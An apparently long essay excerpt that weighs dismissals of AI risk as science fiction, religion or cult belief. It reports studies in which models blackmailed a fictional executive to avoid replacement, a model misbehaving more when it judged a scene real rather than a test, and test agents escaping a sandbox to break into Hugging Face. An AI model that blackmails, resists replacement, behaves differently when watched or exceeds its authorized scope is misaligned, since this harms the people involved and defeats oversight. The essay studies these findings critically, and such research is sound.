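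GPT-4.1 behaved much like Stuart Russell's coffee robot. It never blackmailed Johnson merely to avoid replacement, but did so in most runs when replacement also threatened its assigned goal. Claude Opus 4's behavior is harder to explain that way. When replacement was the only threat, it had no assigned goal, and the emails said that its successor would have the same priorities and perform better. An agent that cared only about results should have welcomed the change. Some models wrote that they distrusted the emails, but others went straight to statements that a computer in a film might make, such as "Self-preservation is critical."

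Anthropic acknowledged that it had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and that it knew of no such behavior in real use. It also warned of a "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after the playwright Anton Chekhov's advice that a gun hanging on the wall in the first act should go off later. A model may likewise tend to use every striking fact in the prompt, including the affair.

### Runs the model called real

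Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or in real use, to see whether that judgment affected its behavior. In 500 runs, the model classified the situation as a test 324 times and as real 107 times, and gave no verdict 69 times. It blackmailed Johnson in 55.1 percent of the runs it classified as real and 6.5 percent of those it classified as a test.

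This counts against the simplest role-play explanation, that the model blackmails people because it knows the scene is invented. Anthropic suggested that its tests might even understate misbehavior in more realistic situations. But the researchers did not control whether the model judged the scene real, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. A model already playing a threatened machine might be more likely to call the threat real, since characters in thrillers rarely say they are fictional. Anthropic also cautioned that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its behavior.

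The instruction to decide whether it was in a test had a large effect of its own. Even if the model had blackmailed Johnson in every run in which it gave no verdict, the overall rate would have been 30 percent, compared with at least 86 percent without the instruction. Reminding the model that it might be in a test evidently prevented most of the blackmail, and good behavior is weaker evidence of safety if the model suspects a test.

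### The comparison with ape language

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute criticized the whole line of research on "scheming," in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals. The paper compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs, and on first seeing a swan she signed "water bird." Researchers collected such moments and thought they were close to a breakthrough. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs.

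Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and uses words such as "pretending" that the results don't justify. One anecdote they discuss is about GPT-4. The historian Yuval Noah Harari said on American television that the model could not solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out robots, so it hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and told him that it had a vision impairment. Quanta Magazine called Harari's version "wildly misleading." Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. The model may still have lied, but it showed much less initiative than Harari's version suggested.

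Summerfield and colleagues also propose an easy control. In some studies, researchers tell a model both to complete its task at all costs and to shut down, then report any wavering as resistance to shutdown. The control would instead give the model conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it wavered just as much, the shutdown result would show only that the model handles contradictory instructions badly.

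They object that the blackmail scene left the models no other option, so the rates are weak evidence of how often models would do this in the real world. Anthropic had said much the same. But the study avoided some of the other faults on their list. It had control runs, counted outcomes over 100 runs per model, and tested Claude Opus 4 with eight different goals, all of which led to at least some leaks. The lowest leak rate, 2 percent, came from a goal that put ethical principles first.

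Summerfield and colleagues compare a language model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being willing to hurt anyone offstage. This is a good reason not to infer a model's wishes from what it says in a role. But the consequences can still be real, because an agent with a working email account sends real emails whichever character it is playing. A model may also have no self apart from the characters it plays. In February 2026 Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* summarized a view in which Claude is "something like a character in an AI-generated story." If that is right, the useful question is which character appears in which circumstances, and how reliably.

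Summerfield and colleagues call for stricter methods because they think the risks deserve to be taken seriously. They do not claim that scheming is impossible, and they say it could happen because training text is full of human plots that models can copy.

### Stories in the training text

If models learn bad behavior from stories about bad machines, the science-fiction comparison identifies a cause of risk as well as a weakness in the evidence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises a version of this idea, that text predicting AI will be hard to align might become a self-fulfilling prophecy, and suggests that developers could filter it out of the training data. But a model that had never read about the problem might be less help in solving it.

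In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the idea by training four small language models from scratch on different amounts of text about AI. They then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In a scenario based on AI 2027, for example, the model designs its own successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. For about two thirds of the scenarios, the team had written documents showing AI systems in similar situations and added them to the training text of two of the models. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

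| Training text | Scenarios the added documents covered | Scenarios they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary text about AI led the models to make worse choices, and adding examples of good behavior helped far more than removing that text. Extra documents about misaligned AI had little effect, and that effect did not carry over to new scenarios. After the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the model trained on these documents chose the misaligned action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behavior easier to train away, so removing every frightening story could be a mistake.

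The filter removed both text about fictional computers such as HAL and technical writing about AI risk, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of novels from that of research papers. The models were also far weaker than current commercial ones, and the test had them choose between two written answers, which is much simpler than acting as an agent. Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the training runs to see how much the results varied by chance.

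Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Anthropic's own models had resorted to blackmail. They concluded that Claude 4's safety training had consisted mostly of chat, which did not prepare it to work as an agent with tools. They think the model took the blackmail prompt for "the beginning of a dramatic story" and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. One piece of evidence comes from a related test about sabotaging cancer research, in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scene had a name other than Claude.

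They then trained models on invented stories in which an AI behaves well. Misbehavior fell significantly, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Training on both the stories and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

Anthropic drew a stronger conclusion on X, saying it believed the original source of the behavior was internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation (Euronews, 2026). Its experiments fit that explanation but don't establish it, because Anthropic added good stories without removing the bad ones. Good stories could reduce the behavior even if bad ones hadn't caused it. Tice and colleagues did remove text, so their experiment tests the cause more directly, though on much smaller models.

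According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on similar scenes, which makes their scores less impressive. Sonnet 4.5 also still misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike its training. Anthropic says its audits cannot yet rule out scenarios in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

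Thubron (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online*, reports that Elon Musk replied to the announcement, "So it was Yud's fault?" with a laughing emoji, meaning Eliezer Yudkowsky, and then added, "Maybe me too." Taken seriously, the joke implies that people who warn about AI help to produce what they fear. That is possible, since Tice and colleagues' filter covered technical warnings as well as fiction, but nobody has measured Yudkowsky's contribution. If so, the danger would be more real, whoever was to blame. Finn (2026), in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, attributes the problem to the thousands of novels and film scripts that repeat the same myths about machines.

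If imitation explains the blackmail, the experiments are weaker evidence for instrumental convergence, because the model did not have to infer that staying switched on would serve its goal, but stronger evidence for the premise of misalignment, since Anthropic had not intended its models to copy fictional villains. They also suggest a remedy, because developers choose their models' training data.

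### Moltbook

The role-play problem also arose outside the laboratory in early 2026, on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January. Some people took posts in which agents seemed to be plotting as evidence that AI systems were organizing themselves. According to *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), some observers thought the site might be a "liftoff" moment for AI agents. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes how agents produced what looked like governments and religions within days.

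People could not post directly, but they ran the agents that did, so an owner could ask for an alarming post. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), which tries to separate human influence from the agents' own behavior, cites a report that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. A screenshot therefore can't show whether an agent, its owner or an intruder was behind a post. Even an agent acting on its own may have done what Kutasov and colleagues suspect Claude did, since a forum full of AI agents is an obvious setting for a story about a machine conspiracy.

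The agents' behavior as a group didn't look much like a conspiracy either. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that agents hardly ever argued with one another and that information seldom left the platform. When the agents' instructions changed, posting volume and spam changed too, sometimes overnight, but their flattering tone and uniform vocabulary stayed the same, which the paper attributed to the underlying models. These findings describe the site in general, so they make the plotting posts weaker evidence but don't explain any particular post.

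### The Hugging Face incident

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a website where researchers share AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into its infrastructure. On July 21, OpenAI said its own models were responsible. It had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model internally, and had told them to behave like attackers. The agents got out of the closed test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, OpenAI said the agents had been "hyper-focused" on finding a solution and had gone to extreme lengths for "a rather narrow testing goal."

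*The Hugging Face Incident*, a website that explains the case in alarmed terms, takes its figures from METR, an organization that tests AI models and investigated the agents' behavior. Of 1,206 agents with available data, roughly 700 took part in the attack. At least 20 considered whether to join the attack or cheat in other ways. Three considered warning people, but METR found no evidence that any agent tried to.

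The incident shows that agents can act beyond their authorized scope outside the laboratory. OpenAI had asked them to carry out attacks but had not authorized one on Hugging Face. Role-play could still be part of the explanation, since the agents may have continued in the hacker role OpenAI gave them. But no researcher scripted the break-in, and the damage did not depend on whether the agents were role-playing.

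OpenAI's account of the incident describes agents pursuing a test result, and METR concluded in August that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scorer worked. These accounts don't show that the agents wanted to harm people or suggest that they were trying to survive. People regained control, although only after the break-in. The risk argument doesn't require malice, so the absence of malice doesn't rebut it. But because people were able to stop these agents, the incident is weak evidence for the premise that people will one day be unable to stop AI agents.

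John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the affair "primarily a public-relations story." He argued that OpenAI had been emphasizing danger since 2019 to signal that its technology is powerful and worth investing in. This may explain OpenAI's choice of words, but it does not explain the attack, which Hugging Face had reported five days earlier without knowing who was behind it. Thickstun did not deny the break-in, and he said language models were getting good at finding security flaws, an ability defenders could also use.

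In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a media lab in Bavaria, said that talk of a model "going rogue" lets a company blame the model for its own failed experiment, and that companies gain from the "science fiction" vibes. This is a fair criticism of how companies talk, and someone who thinks AI is very dangerous could also make it.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a widely shared summary in which three "secret AI civilizations" rose and fell inside OpenAI. Anil Seth called it dangerously misleading, though he agreed that the agents "did unexpectedly bad things" and that companies must greatly improve their tests and sandboxes. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, sided with Seth. He borrowed a remark by the writer Douglas Hofstadter about the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose ideas Hofstadter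 compared to good food blended with dog excrement. The comparison implies that readers cannot separate the sound parts of such an account from the crazy ones.

Some of those who found the incident alarming talked about future attacks and regulation rather than civilizations. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, called it a wake-up call and expected such attacks to become one of the most common kinds, according to Mediafax's *Compania atacată de un agent AI scăpat de sub control*. Two members of Congress proposed a law that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down.

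Three months later, Higgins (2026) wrote in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that the panic had been misplaced, because OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents and they had followed a logical path to an outside server. LeCun had also blamed leaky sandboxes. These explanations are compatible with the warning, since the agents needed both a gap in the restrictions and a reason to use it. People who warn about AI mostly worry about the reason, because a more capable agent with the same kind of goal could find gaps that its makers had missed. If bad engineering was the only problem, agents in well-built tests that clearly state which targets are off limits should stay within those limits even as they become more capable.

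## Comparisons with religion and cults

Critics who compare an AI risk claim to a religion or a cult are usually talking about the people who believe it as well as the claim itself, unlike critics who call it science fiction. This table lists what the comparison may mean.

| What the critic may mean | Evidence that would support it | What it would imply about the risk |
|---|---|---|
| The beliefs have the shape of an apocalyptic religion, with an end time, a savior and a chosen few | Features that a sound warning would not need, such as a paradise for believers | Very little by itself |
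| People hold the beliefs to meet a social need, and evidence had no part in it | Beliefs that stay the same when the evidence changes and rarely arise outside the group | The believers' opinions would be no evidence of danger |
| The group behaves like a cult | Isolation from outsiders, a leader whom nobody may contradict, punishment of dissent | Agreement within the group would count for less |

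A group can fit one row of the table without fitting the others. Many Christians expect the world to end but lead ordinary lives. NXIVM, an American self-improvement group whose leader received a 120-year prison sentence in 2020, controlled its members without prophesying doom.

### Who makes the comparison

While he was chief AI scientist at Meta, LeCun called people who predict an AI catastrophe "apocalyptic cults," according to The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*. He used nearly the same phrase in TIME's *Yann LeCun*, where he also called fears of extinction "preposterous." His posts were mostly about how such predictions affect people. He wrote that nobody should dismiss a risk just because it is frightening, since fear can drive people to find solutions. But he thought that most people who hear these warnings feel powerless, and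 that pessimists "just get depressed and give up, awaiting their fate." He also complained that a small number of radicals, funded by rich and terrified donors, had gained influence over policymakers. Meta had a stake in the matter because it was building the kind of models that those policymakers might restrict.

LeCun was reacting to messages from the chat group of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development. One member described months of grief, and another had trouble sleeping and eating. The messages are good evidence that some people suffer, but the person who shared them said that the warnings did not affect everyone in the group the same way, and people who campaign have not simply given up. Distress also doesn't show that a belief is religious, because other grim expectations can cause it too. *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely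 destructive’* (Angelo, 2026) reports that in May 2026 LeCun said predictions of mass unemployment were also making high school students depressed.

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, called doomers and "singularitarians," who expect self-improving machines to transform the world, similar "eschatological cults" (eschatology is religious teaching about the end of the world). He had heard from people who had stopped saving for retirement because they were sure AI would kill them within 10 to 20 years, and from others who had stopped because they expected AI to bring abundance. He is right about the savings even if the danger is large, because someone who puts the chance of extinction before retirement at 20 percent should still plan for the 80 percent chance that it doesn't happen.

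The most detailed cult comparison is in Marc Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). Andreessen is a venture capitalist, not a working researcher, and the firm he co-founded, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI companies. He wrote that "AI risk" had become a cult with a "full panoply of cult behaviors and beliefs," and that it had drawn in industry experts and wealthy donors. He named one donor, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, whom a jury convicted of fraud later that year. He wrote that California has thousands of cults, most of them harmless and some "very dangerous indeed," and he counted the AI risk movement among them.

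Elsewhere in the essay, Andreessen argued, like LeCun, that AI has no drives because it did not evolve, and he asked what observation would falsify the risk claim. Neither point depends on the passage about cults. He also wrote that impugning people's motives was not enough and that he would consider the arguments on their merits, but he thought the position was so extreme that he would question its supporters' motives as well, which he normally wouldn't do. In marginal notes on the essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs pointed out that Andreessen had already called some of his opponents "manipulative and venal." Jacobs didn't see any plausible way for AI to kill everyone either, but he objected that shouting about cults doesn't answer whether it will.

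Andreessen suggests two other motives. He thinks some builders of AI confess guilt to claim credit for important work, and that professional safety experts "are paid to be doomers." These explanations can't all fit the same person, because someone who exaggerates for a salary isn't a true believer. He advises readers to watch what the builders do and ignore what they say. That is a sensible test of sincerity, and Hinton did act on his words. According to TechSpot, he left his job at Google in 2023 with a warning that AI was becoming increasingly dangerous.

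Timnit Gebru came to her criticism from a very different position. She founded an institute to counter the influence of large technology companies and works on the harm that AI systems do now. Her co-author, the philosopher Émile Torres, spent years among longtermists, who think the effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Torres later turned against the movement. Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping sets of ideas. Transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism are about using technology to surpass human limits. The others are effective altruism, longtermism and rationalism, which aims to improve people's reasoning.

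In a 2024 First Monday paper, Gebru and Torres argued that the wish to build AGI grew out of the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They wrote that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread among people building AGI, who use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. In a public discussion, Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres said the acronym TESCREAL came about because the paper had to list the ideological background of one person after another. Nick Bostrom's included transhumanism, the Extropian movement of the 1990s, close ties to rationalists and effective altruists, and a founding role in longtermism. Gebru said she felt that the movement, which had put hundreds of millions of dollars into companies such as Anthropic, was preventing her from doing her job.

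The paper is mainly about where the goal of AGI came from and whom it harms, and doesn't try to show that AI could never escape control. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to stop trying to build a "presumably all-knowing system" and to build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test. That advice doesn't depend on the history of eugenics, since nobody knows how to test a system with no defined purpose. Some people who fear that AI will cause extinction would gladly accept the advice.

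TESCREAL is less useful as a label for people. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, asks whether it is informative. It covers both Yudkowsky, who thinks the current course of AI will probably kill everyone, and Andreessen, who thinks AI may save the world. Bender and Hanna used it in introducing the people behind *AI 2027*, saying, "They're TESCREALists. We should not be surprised." Knowing whom a forecaster associates with may help a listener decide what assumptions to look for, but not whether a particular estimate of computing power is wrong. Hanna had to ask about data centers to assess that.

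### How closely the beliefs match a religion

Scholars of religion were studying this parallel long before ChatGPT. In "Apocalyptic AI," a 2008 article for the Journal of the American Academy of Religion, Robert Geraci compared ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing with popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. In both, he found writers who feel alienated from the present world, hope for a heavenly new one, and expect people to receive purified bodies to live in it. In the modern version, people copy their minds into machines. Thelot (2026) borrows the phrase "fantastic paradise" from Geraci to describe the future that Moravec and Kurzweil imagine, in "The AI Apocalypse," an essay for the Social Science Research Council.

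Geraci's original examples were mainly about hope. The anthropologist Beth Singler did fieldwork among transhumanists and people preoccupied with superintelligence, and in a 2019 article she described existential hope and existential despair in the same circles. She has also studied social media users who say that the algorithm has "blessed" them, so religious language about AI is not confined to people who fear it. Geraci and Singler study how people talk about AI and what that talk does for them, and their methods are not meant to determine whether the predicted machines will arrive.

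Andreessen's comparison is cruder, but specific enough to check. He copied Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming transformation of all society, and inserted AI in brackets. In the definition, a dramatic event brings about the change, a devout group survives it, and a purified world rewards the believers. The arrival of AI fits the idea of total transformation well, but the rest fits badly because people who warn of extinction want to prevent the event and expect it would kill everyone, including them. Andreessen described the believers' reward as being acknowledged to have been right, which could not happen after an extinction.

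Torres makes a better case for the resemblance. They argue that doomers and accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, imagine the same future, in which people become digital, live forever and settle space. In Torres's view, the two groups differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's institute, DAIR, quotes Torres's judgment that the future visions of effective altruism and accelerationism are "more or less identical." Someone who holds the whole set of beliefs has a friendly superintelligence as a savior and a chosen few who know how to build it. This description fits some early advocates of work on AI risk, including Bostrom, fairly well, but it fits Bengio much less well because he asks for a slowdown and doesn't promise eternal life.

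Even a close resemblance to a religion or cult would be weak evidence that a claim of AI risk is false, because a correct warning of extinction would also predict the end of the human world, call for drastic action and come from people who felt strongly about it. A promised paradise is more informative, because it gives people a motive to believe and a warning need not include one. But it should make a listener more suspicious of the timetable and the hopes than of, say, instrumental convergence, which would be true or false whether or not a paradise was possible.

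Thelot also sets the doom scenario beside a list of dates on which people expected the apocalypse. Andreessen makes a similar point about technology, citing the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old panics about inventions such as electric light and radio. Jacobs asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted a bad outcome, and where those people appear in the archive. Some people have, including the physician Alice Hamilton, who warned in 1925 that leaded gasoline would poison the public. The United States did not ban it for road cars until 1996. If a collection holds 100 warnings that failed and omits 25 that came true, a visitor would conclude that warnings never come true, when 20 percent of them did.

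Also, any record of extinction predictions can contain only failures, because nobody would survive a correct one. The list of failed dates is still a good reason to distrust claims based only on conviction, but it is a poorer guide to claims that give a mechanism, such as the argument that a robot sent to fetch coffee would protect itself so it could finish the errand.

### Whether evidence played a part

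A belief can give its holder friends, a purpose and a sense of importance. Explaining the belief by the needs it meets debunks it only if those needs would have produced it whatever the facts were. One way to test this is to see whether believers change their minds, and why.

Yudkowsky is a difficult case for both sides. According to Torres, he shifted in the early 2000s from looking forward to the singularity to fearing that it could destroy humanity. He kept the same interests and much the same friends, so his social needs don't explain the reversal very well. But he expected machines to transform everything both before and after, so either belief would have met a need to live at the most important moment in history, if he had one.

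Hinton's and Bengio's views are harder to explain by a need for community, because both men had distinguished careers outside the movement. Bengio had also known the argument for years. When he took part in the 2019 online debate between LeCun and Russell, he thought dangerous machines were not imminent, and he became alarmed after chatbots improved. Hinton's stated reasons include the technical point that copies of a digital system can pool what they learn, which Jordan can dispute without knowing about Hinton's social life. Public attention and colleagues' opinions may have influenced both men, but some influence is not enough to support the debunking argument, and their record suggests that evidence also played a part.

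A critic can reply that Hinton and Bengio took the argument from the group, and this is partly true, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky did much to develop and spread it. But the central worry is older than the group. LessWrong, the online forum where much of the modern argument took shape, opened in 2009. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, and in 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Andreessen himself links to an article that calls Wiener the original AI doomer.

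Getting an argument from someone is also different from taking their word for it. A mathematician who checks a stranger's proof no longer has to trust the stranger. But the origin of a view does matter when people count how many experts hold it. If one expert's endorsement triples the odds and so raises a listener's estimate from 5 to 14 percent, two more experts who reach the same view independently raise it to about 59 percent, while two who only repeat the first leave it at 14. Hinton and Bengio fall somewhere between these two cases, because they heard the argument from others but had the training to examine it.

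The 5 percent figure for extinction came from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers run by AI Impacts. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that the organization had received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective." For some questions, respondents had to assume that people would eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the survey never specified how AI would cause extinction.

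These are fair complaints about the questions. People give higher estimates of the consequences when asked to assume that such a machine will exist than when asked how likely the whole chain of events is. The funding shows that the movement influenced which questions researchers heard, but not that it chose their answers, and respondents could have written zero. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to extinction and that her colleagues' views varied. Dietterich's strongest point may be that most respondents had probably not done a careful risk analysis. If so, the 2,778 answers amount to far fewer than 2,778 independent judgments, whoever paid for the survey.

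### Harmful groups on the edge of the rationalist community

The rationalist community is a loose network that formed around Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning and the LessWrong forum. AI risk is one of its main concerns. A few small groups on its edge have done serious harm, and the worst known case involves a group that outsiders call the Zizians.

The name "Zizians" comes from Ziz LaSota, who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area hoping to take part in the rationalist and effective altruist movements. The people it refers to don't use the name or consider themselves a group with a leader. Their ideas combine anarchism, veganism and a theory that the two halves of the brain can have different genders and conflicting interests. They quarreled with two of the community's institutions, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, and the Center for Applied Rationality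 (CFAR), which teaches reasoning. They accused the institutions of misusing donations and discriminating against trans women. In 2019 police arrested LaSota and others at a protest against a CFAR event.

Investigators connect the group with six deaths. Curtis Lind, a California landlord in a rent dispute, said a group attacked him with knives and a sword in November 2022. He shot two people, one of whom died. In late 2022 someone killed a couple in Pennsylvania, and in June 2026 prosecutors charged the couple's daughter, an associate of LaSota's, with murder. In January 2025, before Lind could testify about the 2022 attack, someone stabbed him to death. Three days later Border Patrol agent David Maland and an associate of the group died in a shootout in Vermont. Courts have not yet decided who was responsible, and the trial over the 2022 attack is due to begin in January 2027.

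As of November 2026, prosecutors had not charged LaSota with any of the killings (Moise, 2026, *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare*). She has pleaded not guilty to a federal charge of illegally possessing guns and ammunition. She will represent herself (Fenton, 2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*).

These facts are alarming without exaggeration, and Andreessen's 2023 warning that some cults end in violence deserves some credit. The connection with AI risk is less direct. Prosecutors allege that Lind's killer wanted to stop him from testifying, and Maland had stopped a car for an immigration inspection. Neither man had anything to do with AI. But members of the group counted AI among the threats to all conscious life, and they read a theory of rational decision-making as requiring them to resist perceived wrongs resolutely,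 whatever the consequences. Someone who combines that rule with the belief that everything is at stake can start to see ordinary caution as cowardice.

In a 2025 essay for the magazine Asterisk, the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan, who had criticized the TESCREAL label, counted perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs in the rationalist community. Brennan thought that Yudkowsky's essays imply that anyone who learns to think better can join a small elite shaping humanity's future, and that this attracts people who are unhappy with their lives and ready to act on surprising conclusions. In Brennan's account, the worst outcomes occurred in groups whose members cut themselves off from outsiders and spent long hours analyzing one another's minds. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, compared the Zizians' beliefs to those of a doomsday cult.

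Salamon had tried to keep LaSota out of a fellowship because of LaSota's behavior at earlier events, but a committee overruled Salamon. LaSota frightened CFAR's staff, and the organization was slow to respond. It stopped inviting LaSota after more staff members raised concerns, and the Zizians went on to treat it as an enemy. It would be misleading to cite the Zizians' conduct as typical of the community they had broken with, or to say that the community had no part in how they met.

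The wider community is open in some ways and secretive in others. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, wrote in 2021 that she had been under pressure not to publish an estimate of when advanced AI would arrive, in case open discussion made it arrive sooner. Others in the community disputed parts of her account. If she is right, people may not have heard doubts about timing for a while. Yet she published her complaint on LessWrong, where members also argue in public about whether the risk is real. Torres left the longtermists and built a career on criticizing them. Both kinds of criticism would be much harder in a group that punished dissent as a cult does.

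A group's cult-like conduct wouldn't settle whether its arguments are correct. Ancient writers describe the followers of Pythagoras as a secretive brotherhood that refused to eat beans. According to legend, a member drowned for revealing that some lengths, such as the square root of 2, are not ratios of whole numbers. Anyone can check the proof of that claim. A group's conduct matters more when outsiders can't check its claims. If doubters leave or keep quiet, a survey of the remaining members will find a high probability of doom whatever the evidence is. Listeners should therefore discount a figure from a close-knit group more heavily than they discount the group's published reasoning.

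### Enthusiasts for rapid AI development

Critics make the same comparison about people who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and some of Andreessen's writing fits it well. He opens his 2023 essay by bringing "the good news," the literal meaning of "gospel." He promises every child an AI tutor with "the machine version of infinite love," and calls the spread of AI a moral obligation. Jacobs noticed that the same essay later compares AI to a toaster. Later that year Andreessen published a manifesto for "techno-optimism" on the website of his firm, a16z, in which many sentences begin with "We believe." A commentary on the website Genetic Literacy Project called it "more a religious catechism than a 'manifesto.'"

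Morris, in *What is TESCREALism?*, applies the comparison to both enthusiasts and doomers. He says that Kurzweil's singularity, when superintelligence solves all human problems, "maps neatly" to the Christian Rapture, in which believers rise to heaven, and that effective altruism has become a far-right cult in scientific clothing. He admires the work of Gebru and Torres but found the connection they draw between eugenics and the hope of expanding through the universe "maybe strained," because people have long imagined progress. Engineers with religious motives could still succeed in building AGI, so his charge that it is a religious project doesn't settle whether it is possible.

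Geraci now attributes much of the language to money. In Value the Markets' *AI Apocalypse?*, he says that twenty years ago the fantasy "wasn't really generating a lot of money," whereas Sam Altman now has a financial incentive to say that AGI is close. Andreessen's remark about people "paid to be doomers" is a similar explanation. In both cases, the incentive is a reason to want other evidence for a claim, but it does not show that the claim is false.

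In *The Pope vs. Silicon Valley*, Newport reports that Altman admitted in 2026 to having been "pretty wrong" in predicting that AI would automate large numbers of jobs. If Altman was honestly correcting himself in response to evidence, that would count against the idea that he holds his views as a faith. Newport suspects the admission was damage control, and would rather executives build things people want and "leave the religion to the Pope."

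## What laughter does in a scientific community

When a researcher laughs at an AI risk claim, the laugh reaches colleagues as well as the person who made the claim. Sociologists and social psychologists offer several explanations of what such laughter does in a group. Most of their evidence comes from other sciences or everyday life, and none of the explanations depends on whether the claim is true.

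### Boundary-work

Thomas Gieryn, an American sociologist, introduced the term boundary-work in a 1983 article in the American Sociological Review to describe how scientists distinguish science from non-science. He studied what scientists said about science in public and what they stood to gain, rather than trying to define science correctly.

One of his cases was John Tyndall, the physicist who succeeded Michael Faraday at the Royal Institution in London and campaigned for more money and authority for science. Tyndall changed his description of science to suit the rival he was facing. He called it practical and grounded in experiment when arguing against the clergy, but a search for knowledge worth pursuing for its own sake when arguing against engineers and mechanics, who could claim to be more practical than scientists.

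Another case was phrenology, the study of character from the shape of the skull. Anatomists in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh called it unscientific, and the phrenologist George Combe failed to get a university chair in 1836. The third case was a 1982 US National Academy of Sciences report that opposed government limits on publishing research that might help the Soviet Union. Gieryn concluded that scientists draw boundaries to extend their authority, shut out rivals, and protect their independence, partly by blaming people outside science for its harmful uses.

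By calling a worry science fiction, AI researchers can suggest that it belongs to novelists, that philosophers and bloggers who share it have no standing in the field, and that regulators have no reason to act on it. Michael Jordan also drew a boundary around who was qualified to speak when he remarked that Geoffrey Hinton had never created a company offering real services.

But Gieryn's cases are speeches, articles and reports rather than jokes, so extending them to laughter is an inference. A boundary between science and non-science can also be correct even if it serves the interests of the people who draw it. The Edinburgh anatomists had positions to protect, and they were right that bumps on the skull do not reveal character. The phrenologists' broader idea that different parts of the brain do different things has survived.

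### How scientists joke

In "Joking Apart" (Social Studies of Science, 1982), the sociologists Michael Mulkay and Nigel Gilbert examined humor among biochemists who studied how cells store energy. They had interviewed more than 30 of them about a long and bitter dispute in the field. In their papers, the biochemists presented their conclusions as following from the evidence and hardly mentioned themselves, but in conversation they talked about ambition, stubbornness, luck and personal dislike.

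Many scientists' jokes contrast how they write about research with what happens in the laboratory. One popular kind was a list that translated the stock phrases of scientific papers, so that "typical results" meant the best results. The joke works only for people who know both the writing and the laboratory work.

In a companion article, Gilbert and Mulkay reported that the biochemists usually attributed views they thought correct to the evidence, and views they thought mistaken to the personalities and circumstances of the people who held them. Researchers on both sides of the dispute did this, so it did not show who was right. Yann LeCun does the same when he gives engineering reasons for his own view of AI and attributes the opposing view to paranoia.

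The jokes Mulkay and Gilbert studied were mostly about scientists' own conduct, and they show that a group can laugh at something it still takes seriously. Mulkay and Gilbert did not claim that joking suppresses ideas.

### Ridicule as discipline

In his 2005 book *Laughter and Ridicule*, the British social psychologist Michael Billig objected to the popular belief that humor is simply healthy and brings people together. He argued that people follow many unwritten rules because they dread embarrassment, and that ridicule is how others make them feel it. For example, small children learn what to be embarrassed about when adults laugh at their mistakes.

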